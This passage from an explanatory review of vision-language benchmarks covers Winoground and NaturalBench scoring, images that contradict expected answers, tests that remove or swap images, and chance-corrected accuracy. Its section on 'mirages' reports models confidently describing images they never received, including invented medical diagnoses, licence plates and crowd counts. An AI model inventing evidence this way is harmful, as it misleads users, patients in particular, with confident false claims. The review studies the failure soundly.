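Models with similar group scores can also differ greatly in how well they find the right image among many. Diwan and colleagues had models search all 800 Winoground images for the one that fitted each caption. The right image was among CLIP's top ten for 81.3% of the captions, compared with 26.5% for LXMERT, although their group scores were only four points apart.

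They also tested whether the models' text encoders could tell the two captions apart. They reworded each caption in several ways, and the versions of one caption were easy to separate from those of the other. Using the rewordings did not improve the matching. They concluded that the main difficulty may be combining the image with the text, whereas Dumpala and colleagues blamed the text encoders for failures on SUGARCREPE++. That test differs in requiring a model to recognise that differently worded captions mean the same thing.

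### Newer models on Winoground

Models that compare one vector for the image with one for the text have improved little since 2022. SigLIP 2-Giant, released in 2025, still has a below-chance group score. Miranda and colleagues divided each image into overlapping crops and matched these to phrases from the caption, which raised SigLIP 2-Giant's group score on all 400 items from 13.25% to 14.75% but lowered CLIP's from 8.75% to 6.75%. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports group scores between 6.8% and 17.5% for four automatic measures of image-text fit, all built on CLIP or BLIP-2.

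Some generative models do far better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) scored each pairing by the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. GPT-4.1 had a group score of 69.75% with this method. SmolVLM, a generative model with only 256 million parameters, had 7.25%, so being generative is not enough by itself for a high score.

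*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) instead counts a Winoground item as correct only if the model answers correctly for all four combinations of image and question. Each combination has two possible answers, so guessing succeeds one time in 16, compared with one time in six under the other method. Results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Scoring the best overall matching

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. They propose a matching score, which counts an item as correct if the right pairings have a higher total score than the wrong ones (a + d > b + c). This is the same as requiring a positive interaction, so the example with scores between 0.24 and 0.32 would pass. There are two possible matchings, so chance is 50%.

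| Model | How it scores a combination | Group score (%) | Matching score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | | 16.67 | 50.00 |
| CLIP-B16 | Similarity | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| SigLIP-B16 | Similarity | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| SigLIP-L16 | Similarity | 13.00 | 69.50 |
| SmolVLM | Probability of "yes" | 7.25 | 61.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | Probability of "yes" | 69.75 | 91.38 |

The group score does hide the fact that CLIP's scores contain some information about which caption belongs with which image. On 400 items, random matching would exceed 55% only about once in 40 runs, so even CLIP's 60% is unlikely to be luck.

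However, the chance level also rises by 33 points, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. SigLIP-B16's score rises from 10.25% to 67%, but that is only 17 points above chance on the new measure. The matching score also uses the constraint that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images, and a model does not have this information when it scores one combination at a time.

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 surpasses people on Winoground, but they compare its matching score of 91.38% with a human group score of 85.5%. Any item that passes the group test also passes the matching test, so the human matching score must be at least 85.5%. GPT-4.1's group score is about 16 points below the human group score.

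They reply that the matching score can be converted into a group score by training the model on its own chosen matchings until it reproduces them. This is true, but the training adds no evidence that the original model could overcome its preferences. They also propose a longer procedure, which gives the paper its name. It trains the model on the matchings with the largest margins, then repeats the process with the updated model's matchings, gradually including less certain items. This raised SigLIP-B16's matching score from 67% to 72.5% without using any correct answers, but the higher score is for a model adapted to the test images.

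In another experiment, SigLIP-B16 had to assign all 800 captions to the 800 images, one to each, without being given which images and captions belonged to the same item. It got 44.38% right. Random assignment would get almost none right, so the model clearly relates images to text. But a model that always found the right item and then chose between its two captions at random would get 50%, so this result is not evidence that SigLIP-B16 understands word order.

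A positive interaction can also arise even if a model doesn't really combine the image and text. Suppose the model multiplies an image value by a caption value instead of adding them. With image values of 0.9 and 0.5 and caption values of 0.8 and 0.4, the four scores are as follows.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The right pairings total 0.92 and the wrong ones 0.76, so the item passes the matching test even though the model prefers caption 1 for both images. This happens whenever the higher-valued image belongs with the higher-valued caption, such as when an ordinary scene has an ordinary caption. The group score avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

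In *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026), removing the content that an item's two candidates share raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, while its text score stayed at 31%. All five models tested gained 21 to 27 points in group score. These gains fit the view that image preferences had caused many of the failures. In the 69% of items that CLIP still failed, it preferred the wrong caption for at least one image.

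### The same design with questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) adapts the design to models that answer questions. Each group has two images and two questions. The answer to question 1 might be "yes" for image 1 and "no" for image 2, with the answers reversed for question 2. As with VQA v2's pairs, a model that ignores the images cannot pass. A model also fails every group if it adds separate scores for the image and the question and answers "yes" when the sum is above a fixed threshold. The two image-question pairs that need a "yes" have the same combined total as the two that need a "no", so the first two cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

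The researchers searched two collections of captioned photographs for pairs that models such as CLIP matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions with different answers for the two images. Two people answered each question for each image, and the researchers kept an item only if both agreed on the right answer. This produced 1,900 groups in English, or 7,600 combinations of image and question. Because the pairs were selected using CLIP's mistakes, the test may be especially hard for the many generative models that use CLIP to encode images.

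The text-only model GPT-3.5 did not beat chance on this benchmark, even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers. On older benchmarks, the same kind of training sometimes let it match a vision-language model trained with the images.

The benchmark reports the share of single answers that are correct, the share of questions answered correctly for both images, and the share of groups with all four answers correct. The last column below is single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the expected group accuracy if errors were independent.

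| | Single answers (%) | Questions, both images (%) | Groups (%) | Groups if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
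| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |

A model that repeats its answer for both images makes exactly one error on that question. This spreads its errors over many groups and pushes group accuracy below the value in the last column. The gap is large for BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 but almost absent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which suggests that the newer models repeat answers less. The comparison is rough, because errors that cluster in difficult groups raise group accuracy relative to that value, as the human scores show. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are from 2025, and later models probably score higher.

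*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) applies this measure to four multimodal reasoning models. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) builds similar groups by randomly pairing questions from an existing benchmark. Random pairing removes the need to search for confusing images, but the paired images are probably easier to tell apart.

Many wrong answers on NaturalBench come from models' tendency to answer "yes", or "B" when the options have letters. To estimate the effect of this bias, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers and adjusted the threshold for each group so that the model gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment also raises chance accuracy from 6.3% to 16.7%, because the two right pairings now only have to score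 higher than the other two, as in Winoground's group score. Even so, the models' probabilities clearly contained information about the images that their answers did not reflect.

*NaturalBench* acknowledges that this adjustment breaks the rules of the original task, in which a model answers one question about one image. Zhu and colleagues' matching score has the same limitation. Someone who asks a model about a single photograph has no second photograph with the opposite answer with which to correct the model's bias.

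## Showing images that contradict the expected answer

A model that fails a contrastive pair may have followed its language prior or missed the difference between the images. Test builders can distinguish these cases by using an image that contradicts the expected answer. For example, a model asked the color of a blue banana will answer "yellow" if it follows its prior and "blue" if it follows the image.

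Such images are hard to find among ordinary photographs, but image generators can now make them on request.

### Three images for each question

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. One item states that soccer balls are typically spheres, then asks for the shape of the ball in the image. The ball is a sphere in one image, a cube in another and a torus (ring) in the third.

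Let a_prior be the expected answer to question Q, and let a_test be the correct answer for an image I that contradicts a_prior. The design requires the following:

- **From the question alone:** P(a_prior | Q) is high and P(a_test | Q) is low.
- **With the image:** P(a_test | Q, I) is high and P(a_prior | Q, I) is low.

Luo and colleagues used people's expectations as a guide to these probabilities. They generated the images with DALL-E 3 and Flux, sometimes making hundreds before finding one that fitted.

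A model that always gives the expected answer gets all 300 ordinary images right and all 600 contradicting images wrong. The table shows accuracy with and without the opening statement of the usual fact.

| | Ordinary images, with fact (%) | Contradicting images, with fact (%) | Ordinary images, no fact (%) | Contradicting images, no fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.67 | 98.33 | 96.67 | 98.67 |
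| GPT-4o, no images | 92.33 | 0.00 | 71.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 91.00 | 66.17 | 87.67 | 56.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 59.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 81.00 | 35.33 | 73.67 | 41.50 |

GPT-4o's results without images confirm that the questions strongly suggest the expected answer. With images, it still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly when the image contradicted that answer. Stating the usual fact lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on these images but raised GPT-4o's by ten points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact helped GPT-4o by clarifying which property the question was about.

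The scores do not record which wrong answer a model gave. Asked which animal stores fat in its humps, four leading models answered "camel", even when the image showed the humps on a horse or a tiger. But when the image showed a moon with twelve sides, three of the four answered "octagonal". That is also wrong, but a model that relied on prior knowledge would have answered "round".

Some low scores also have little to do with priors. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% on the contradicting images because it usually ignored the instruction to answer in one word. Counting its longer correct answers would raise the score to 45%.

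### Familiar objects with an altered part

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) also recorded the models' wrong answers. They altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken, and asked models to count using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered images, all five identified every subject and gave every count correctly. On altered images, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar answer. These averages include a set of optical illusions, which the table omits because that set mixes original and altered drawings. The last column shows familiar answers as a share of all wrong answers.

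| What changed | Correct (%) | Familiar answer (%) | Other (%) | Familiar share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals: one leg added | 2.1 | 94.1 | 3.7 | 96 |
| Logos: a stripe, ring or similar part changed | 6.1 | 93.0 | 0.9 | 99 |
| Flags: one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 | 1.8 | 98 |
| Chess sets: one piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 | 5.8 | 92 |
| Game boards: one row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 | 4.3 | 96 |
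| Invented grids: one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 | 34.1 | 56 |

For the invented grids, the "familiar" answer is the one that would fit the surrounding cells. On the other five topics, nearly every error matched what is normally true of the subject.

Vo and colleagues also asked simpler yes/no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs". The models answered correctly for all the original images but for only 25.11% of the altered ones.

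### What the wrong answers reveal

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is recalling the usual number or counting badly. Here are invented results for two models that each answer 100 questions about five-legged dogs and 100 about unfamiliar shapes with five prongs.

| | Image-consistent ("five") | Prior-consistent ("four") | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, dogs | 40 | 54 | 6 |
| Model A, shapes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
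| Model B, dogs | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Model B, shapes | 42 | 23 | 35 |

Each model answers correctly for 40 of the dogs. The prior-consistent error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong and match the prior, is 54% for model A and 24% for model B. These answers make up 90% of A's errors on dogs and 40% of B's.

Some of the "four" answers for five-legged dogs would occur even if the model had no expectations about dogs, because a model that misses a leg also answers "four". The number of "four" answers for the shapes is an estimate of how many. Model A answers "four" for 54 dogs but only 10 shapes, so about 44 of its answers for dogs are probably due to its expectations. Model B answers "four" about equally often for both, so it probably just counts badly.

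The share of errors that match the expected answer can mislead if the error rate isn't reported with it. If a model makes only two errors in 100 answers, and both are the expected "four", that share is 100% even though the model rarely follows its prior.

Most of Vo and colleagues' edits change a count by one, so some of the answers that matched the familiar number could be simple miscounts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used many larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. On 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They chose the familiar number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the familiar number made up 77% of their errors. Each question had three wrong options, including the familiar number, so random errors would match it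 about a third of the time. When the models wrote their own answers, the familiar number still made up about 74% of errors.

### Other explanations for the errors

#### Altered images are unlike the training images

A model might fail because it processes altered pictures poorly, regardless of any bias toward the expected answer. In Vo and colleagues' study, people who saw each altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, they scored 50%, compared with 2.12% for the models. The pictures are therefore clear to people, but models could still process them poorly.

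Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. The encoder's output therefore differed between the two groups. However, only the images of five-legged animals had been edited, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing.

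Other tests don't use edited photographs. Vo and colleagues drew their flags, chess sets and game boards with code, and models failed on these too. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) reverses one arrow in a software diagram to create the conflict. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on generated images of things with unusual part counts and includes a control set of real images. The two sets were about equally hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

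#### Counting is hard in itself

Perfect counts on ordinary images are weak evidence that a model can count, since it can answer "four legs" once it recognises a dog. As a better control, Vo and colleagues tested the same counts with plain rectangles, which have no usual number. LLaVA-OneVision-S told four rectangles from five 65.52% of the time, but four legs from five only 49.71% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. The familiar subject made the task harder, but this model was also poor at counting rectangles.

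Alzahrani and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. Counting difficulty therefore explains part of the gap, but not why models gave the familiar number for about two thirds of the images with a part removed and only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Three legs should be easier to count than five. A model may treat a missing leg as hidden behind another, although people rarely made this mistake.

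Models that mark each object before counting do much better on legs. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, counted legs correctly on 74.36% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals. Molmo-72B reached 90.11% when it used pointing. These results are good evidence that the images are clear enough for models, as well as people, to count the legs.

Priors also affect answers to questions that don't involve counting. Most of ViLP's questions ask what something is, and Lan and colleagues include questions about materials, such as whether a ceramic mug has a furry surface.

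#### A model may treat the change as a mistake in the picture

If a model detects the fifth leg but answers "four" because it takes the extra leg for an image error, telling it to expect alterations should help a lot. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, which raised average accuracy on the altered images by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge, which added 1.87 points.

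Stronger hints had a larger but less clear effect. Vo and colleagues showed labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal to two models, told them the labels had been verified, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| | Correct (%) | Familiar answer (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no help | 9.5 | 79.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.8 | 30.4 | 8.8 |
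| o4-mini, no help | 0.2 | 97.3 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.3 | 13.0 | 78.7 |

GPT-4.1 may have counted more carefully, but it could also have guessed "five" from the example and the hint. o4-mini largely stopped giving the familiar number but still miscounted, so a model with a low prior-consistent error rate may still read the image poorly. In some replies, o4-mini questioned whether the examples were labeled correctly, which fits the idea that some models resist evidence they find implausible.

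#### The expectation may come from the picture

ViLP's priors are linguistic, since GPT-4o could produce the expected answers from the questions alone. Vo and colleagues' questions do not name the animal, so a model needs the image to know whether two legs or four is normal. A model that answers "two" for a three-legged chicken and "four" for a five-legged dog has used the image to recognise each animal but has not counted the legs correctly, which is different from unimodal collapse onto the text.

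Alzahrani and colleagues tested the role of words by replacing names such as "parrot" with "animal". Accuracy and the rate of familiar answers hardly changed, so recognising the subject in the picture was enough to trigger the expectation. Words can still strengthen this expectation, since average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56% when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each image.

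Hiding the surroundings had the opposite effect. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, sometimes leaving only the parts to be counted, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the familiar answer fell from 75.70% to 35.12% of replies. Some of this gain may have come from making the parts easier to find. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and in place while blurring everything else, which raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. But the subject was often still recognisable from the parts themselves, so this probably understates the effect of recognition.

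When a model is shown a picture of a chicken, the expected answer may come from a fact that the model learned from text. Such facts can't be the only cause of the errors, because the pattern in the invented grids exists only in the image, and 56% of errors on the grids still followed it.

### Newer models, longer reasoning and zooming

Vo and colleagues also tested two newer models. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, well above the original average of 17.05%, but Grok-4 scored only 17.71%. GPT-5 did much better on chess pieces (84.72%) than on animal legs (4.76%).

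*CounterCount* includes models released as late as July 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary images but 47.5% on altered ones. Two smaller models with downloadable weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered images, scoring 64.6% and 62.1%. People scored 97.5%.

Those results are for models with extended reasoning switched off. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on for four Qwen and Gemma models, allowing up to 16,384 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose as a model's reasoning got longer, peaked at about 40%, and then fell. Long reasoning may not have caused the fall, since models may reason longest about the hardest questions.

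Zooming in has helped some models. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, gave models an enlarged or cropped view of the altered part along with the question. Their prompts also drew attention to the usual fact, which makes this a hard test. The last column gives the change in accuracy with whichever view worked better for each model.

| | Original images (%) | Altered images (%) | Familiar answer to altered images (%) | Change with crop or zoom (points) |
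|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | −0.7 |

For InternVL3.5-38B, cropping reduced familiar answers by 2.8 points, but unclear or off-target answers rose by 8.5, so accuracy still fell. Across all eight models tested, neither view helped with counting. Showing the original and altered images together raised accuracy for seven of the eight, including GPT-5, which gained 7.8 points.

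Sun and colleagues chose the region to enlarge, but a model working alone has to identify when an image needs a closer look. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming, which it used on 29.66% of questions. Its average accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. When it used the tools, its accuracy averaged 51.59%, but was only 8.33% on animal legs.

Lan and colleagues also built a new benchmark to find the failures that remain. They kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered incorrectly, then had people check that the questions and answers were valid. Six recent models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. Because of this selection, the scores cannot show whether models have improved since 2025, but they suggest that models from different companies share many weaknesses. Although the questions were selected for Gemini's mistakes, the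 five models from other companies scored only between 14% and 20% on objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a five-legged chair.

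## Removing, blanking or swapping the image

In a deletion test, researchers run an existing benchmark a second time without its images and compare the two scores. This can be done with any benchmark and, unlike tests with contradicting images, doesn't require a new picture for each question. The second score depends on what replaces the image, what the prompt says about it, and how many questions a model would get right by guessing.

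### What replaces the image

| What the model receives | What the score measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No image | What the model can answer from the text | The model may refuse to answer |
| A grey or black image | The same, for models that cannot run without an image | "No" becomes a truthful answer to "Is there a dog?" |
| The image with noise, blur or black patches | How much visual detail the questions need | Rough shapes and surroundings may be enough |
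| Only some of the image tokens (the vectors that encode the picture) | How much of the encoded image the language model needs | The remaining tokens may carry information about the missing parts |
| Another item's image | Whether the answer depends on this particular image | The other image may happen to fit the question |

A model like CLIP cannot produce a matching score without an image, so it needs a substitute. *TRIAD* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, gives such models a plain grey image. Its text-only condition removes both the reference photograph and the written product details that accompany it, so a lower score may be due to the missing text. Another condition restores these details without the photograph.

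*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of deletion on seven models with downloadable weights. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-32B. POPE has yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, MME has yes/no questions about a range of skills, and A-OKVQA has four-option questions that combine a photograph with general knowledge.

| | Chance (%) | Full image (%) | No image (%) | 75% of the area black (%) | 75% noise (%) |
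|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50 | 96 | 50 | 81 | 60 |
| MME | 50 | 92 | 54 | 81 | 81 |
| A-OKVQA | 25 | 90 | 51 | 72 | 73 |

On POPE, the model did no better than chance without an image but scored 81% when given a quarter of it. The model clearly used the image, though it often needed very little of it. The visible quarter sometimes contains the object itself, and it can also contain clues, such as a strip of road that makes a car likely.

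Blacking out only the object in question is more precise. When Lan, Walter and colleagues did this on POPE, the seven models still said the object was present 67% to 94% of the time. But the black shape keeps the object's outline. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44–84%. Even then, "yes" may be a reasonable guess about what is behind the rectangle. Replacing the object with an unrelated one avoids this problem because only "no" is correct. Six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of these images.

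Dropping image tokens had the smallest effect. Removing three quarters of them at random lowered POPE scores by only about three points for two of the models. The image encoder mixes information between tokens before any are removed, so the remaining tokens can contain information about parts of the image whose own tokens are gone. A small drop in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the image.

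#### Swapping in another image

Swapping the image keeps the input realistic, since the model still receives an ordinary picture of the kind it was trained on. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark for detecting captions used out of context, pairs each image with both a suitable and an unsuitable caption, so the image alone cannot reveal the answer. One classifier trained on these pairs changed at most 1 of its 228 predictions when the test images were swapped or replaced with black ones. The classifier had collapsed to using only the text (unimodal collapse), and the unchanged predictions are more direct evidence of this than an unchanged score would be.

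In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 medical questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model relied on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledged that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

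GPT-5's two scores add up to 135%, which is also good evidence that it used the images. A model that ignores the images can get only one image of each pair right, so its two scores can add up to at most 100%.

Swapping the image can also test whether a model detects the mismatch. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave models each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. The same-field wrong image is the hardest case to judge. Two people who checked a sample of replies disagreed on 46 of 140 replies for these images and 13 of 140 for black ones.

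### What the prompt says about the image

A tester who withholds an image can leave the prompt unchanged, tell the model that the image is missing, or allow it to decline. An unchanged prompt reproduces what happens when an upload fails. Telling the model that the image is missing and still requiring an answer comes closer to measuring how much the text reveals about the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses this second kind of prompt and adds a condition that also hides the question, leaving only the answer options.

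If a model can decline to answer, its score depends partly on how often it does. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so chance is 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 scored 37.7% and GPT-4o scored 3.4%. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Refusals may also explain part of its drop from 66.9% to 37.3% on the full set of NEJM questions.

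Adding "unknown" to the options does not solve the problem. In tests by Lan, Walter and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of questions when the image was 75% noise, but for none when there was no image. Gemma-3-12B's results were similar (78% and 0%).

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models produce a mirage, their term for a description of an image the model was never given. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from medicine to art, that presuppose an image, such as which type of fracture an X-ray shows. They sent the questions without images and didn't mention that the images were missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

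All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most of the rates to between 90% and 100%. The replies were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

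In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment is a better measure of what the model invents than of how readily it invents. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than in the programming interfaces used for the study, but mentioning an attachment brought them back.

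Ahmed and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training data almost never include a question with its image missing, so training does not teach a model what to do in that case. They propose that the model fills the gap with the images it would expect:

P(A | Q, no image) ≈ Σ P(A | Q, I) × P(I | Q)

The sum is over possible images I, each weighted by how common it is for that question in the training data. People tend to photograph moles and scan brains when something may be wrong, so the expected image often shows disease. This fits the pattern in Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly.

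A model with a high mirage rate may still use images when it has them. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. Across ten base models, this cut the mirage rate on such inputs from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in the training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within one point. However, one of the trained models also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions with valid images, depending on the training run.

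### Accuracy without images, corrected for chance

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Two benchmarks use videos, one covers university subjects, and three cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine. The prompts were the same in both conditions, naming the benchmark and referring to the image as if it were there. For multiple-choice questions, they also required the model to choose an option, which discouraged refusals.

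The "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with images. Its average for each model was between 70% and 80%, and its average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. The ratio counts lucky guesses, which are more common when a question has fewer options, so these averages don't show that images account for only a quarter or so of the models' performance.

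The correction for guessing is simple. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. If c is the chance level, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing k without images by k with images gives a corrected ratio:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them, a plain ratio of 0.63. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, which makes chance 25% and the corrected ratio 22.9 / 51.0, or 0.45. MMMU-Pro also has a version with up to ten options, and if chance were 10%, the corrected ratio would be 0.57.

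They give counts for nine combinations of model and benchmark, which allow the same correction. MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine and MicroVQA covers microscopy.

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
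| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still high for benchmarks meant to test vision, but it varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. These counts contradict Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points.

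The correction matters even more for yes/no questions, such as the 430 in their radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD. If a model scored 80% with images and 65% without, the plain ratio would be 0.81 and the corrected one 0.50.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will score 50%, and the formula will give the share of answers it knows as a third. The formula also assumes that guesses succeed at the rate c. If one answer is correct more often than the others, always giving that answer beats chance, and the share of questions it gets right is a better value for c.

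### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, but told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the unchanged prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher with the instruction to guess in 5. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

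They conclude that the model works in two different ways, using hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present but not when it is told to guess. The scores fit this conclusion but don't establish it. The instruction to guess also asked the model to give its reasons, and it came after a prompt that still referred to the image, so more than one thing changed. A model might also become more cautious when told that information is missing.

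Benchmark builders often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess. Whatever the explanation, this method can miss some of them. Including the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the image on both benchmarks tested, which suggests that the model had learned something about them in training.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from the wording by training a text-only baseline on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, it did better than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote plausible explanations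 that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the original model is unlikely to have seen the questions. The model probably succeeded by learning regularities in how the questions and options were written. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on thousands of examples. The text-only baseline probably had the same kind of advantage over people on the 2015 VQA dataset.

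This result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision, since a model can score highly on it without an X-ray. It is not evidence that the other models ignored the X-rays, because they were trained differently. It also provides little evidence about how well radiologists read X-rays compared with a machine.

### Other benchmarks give very different results

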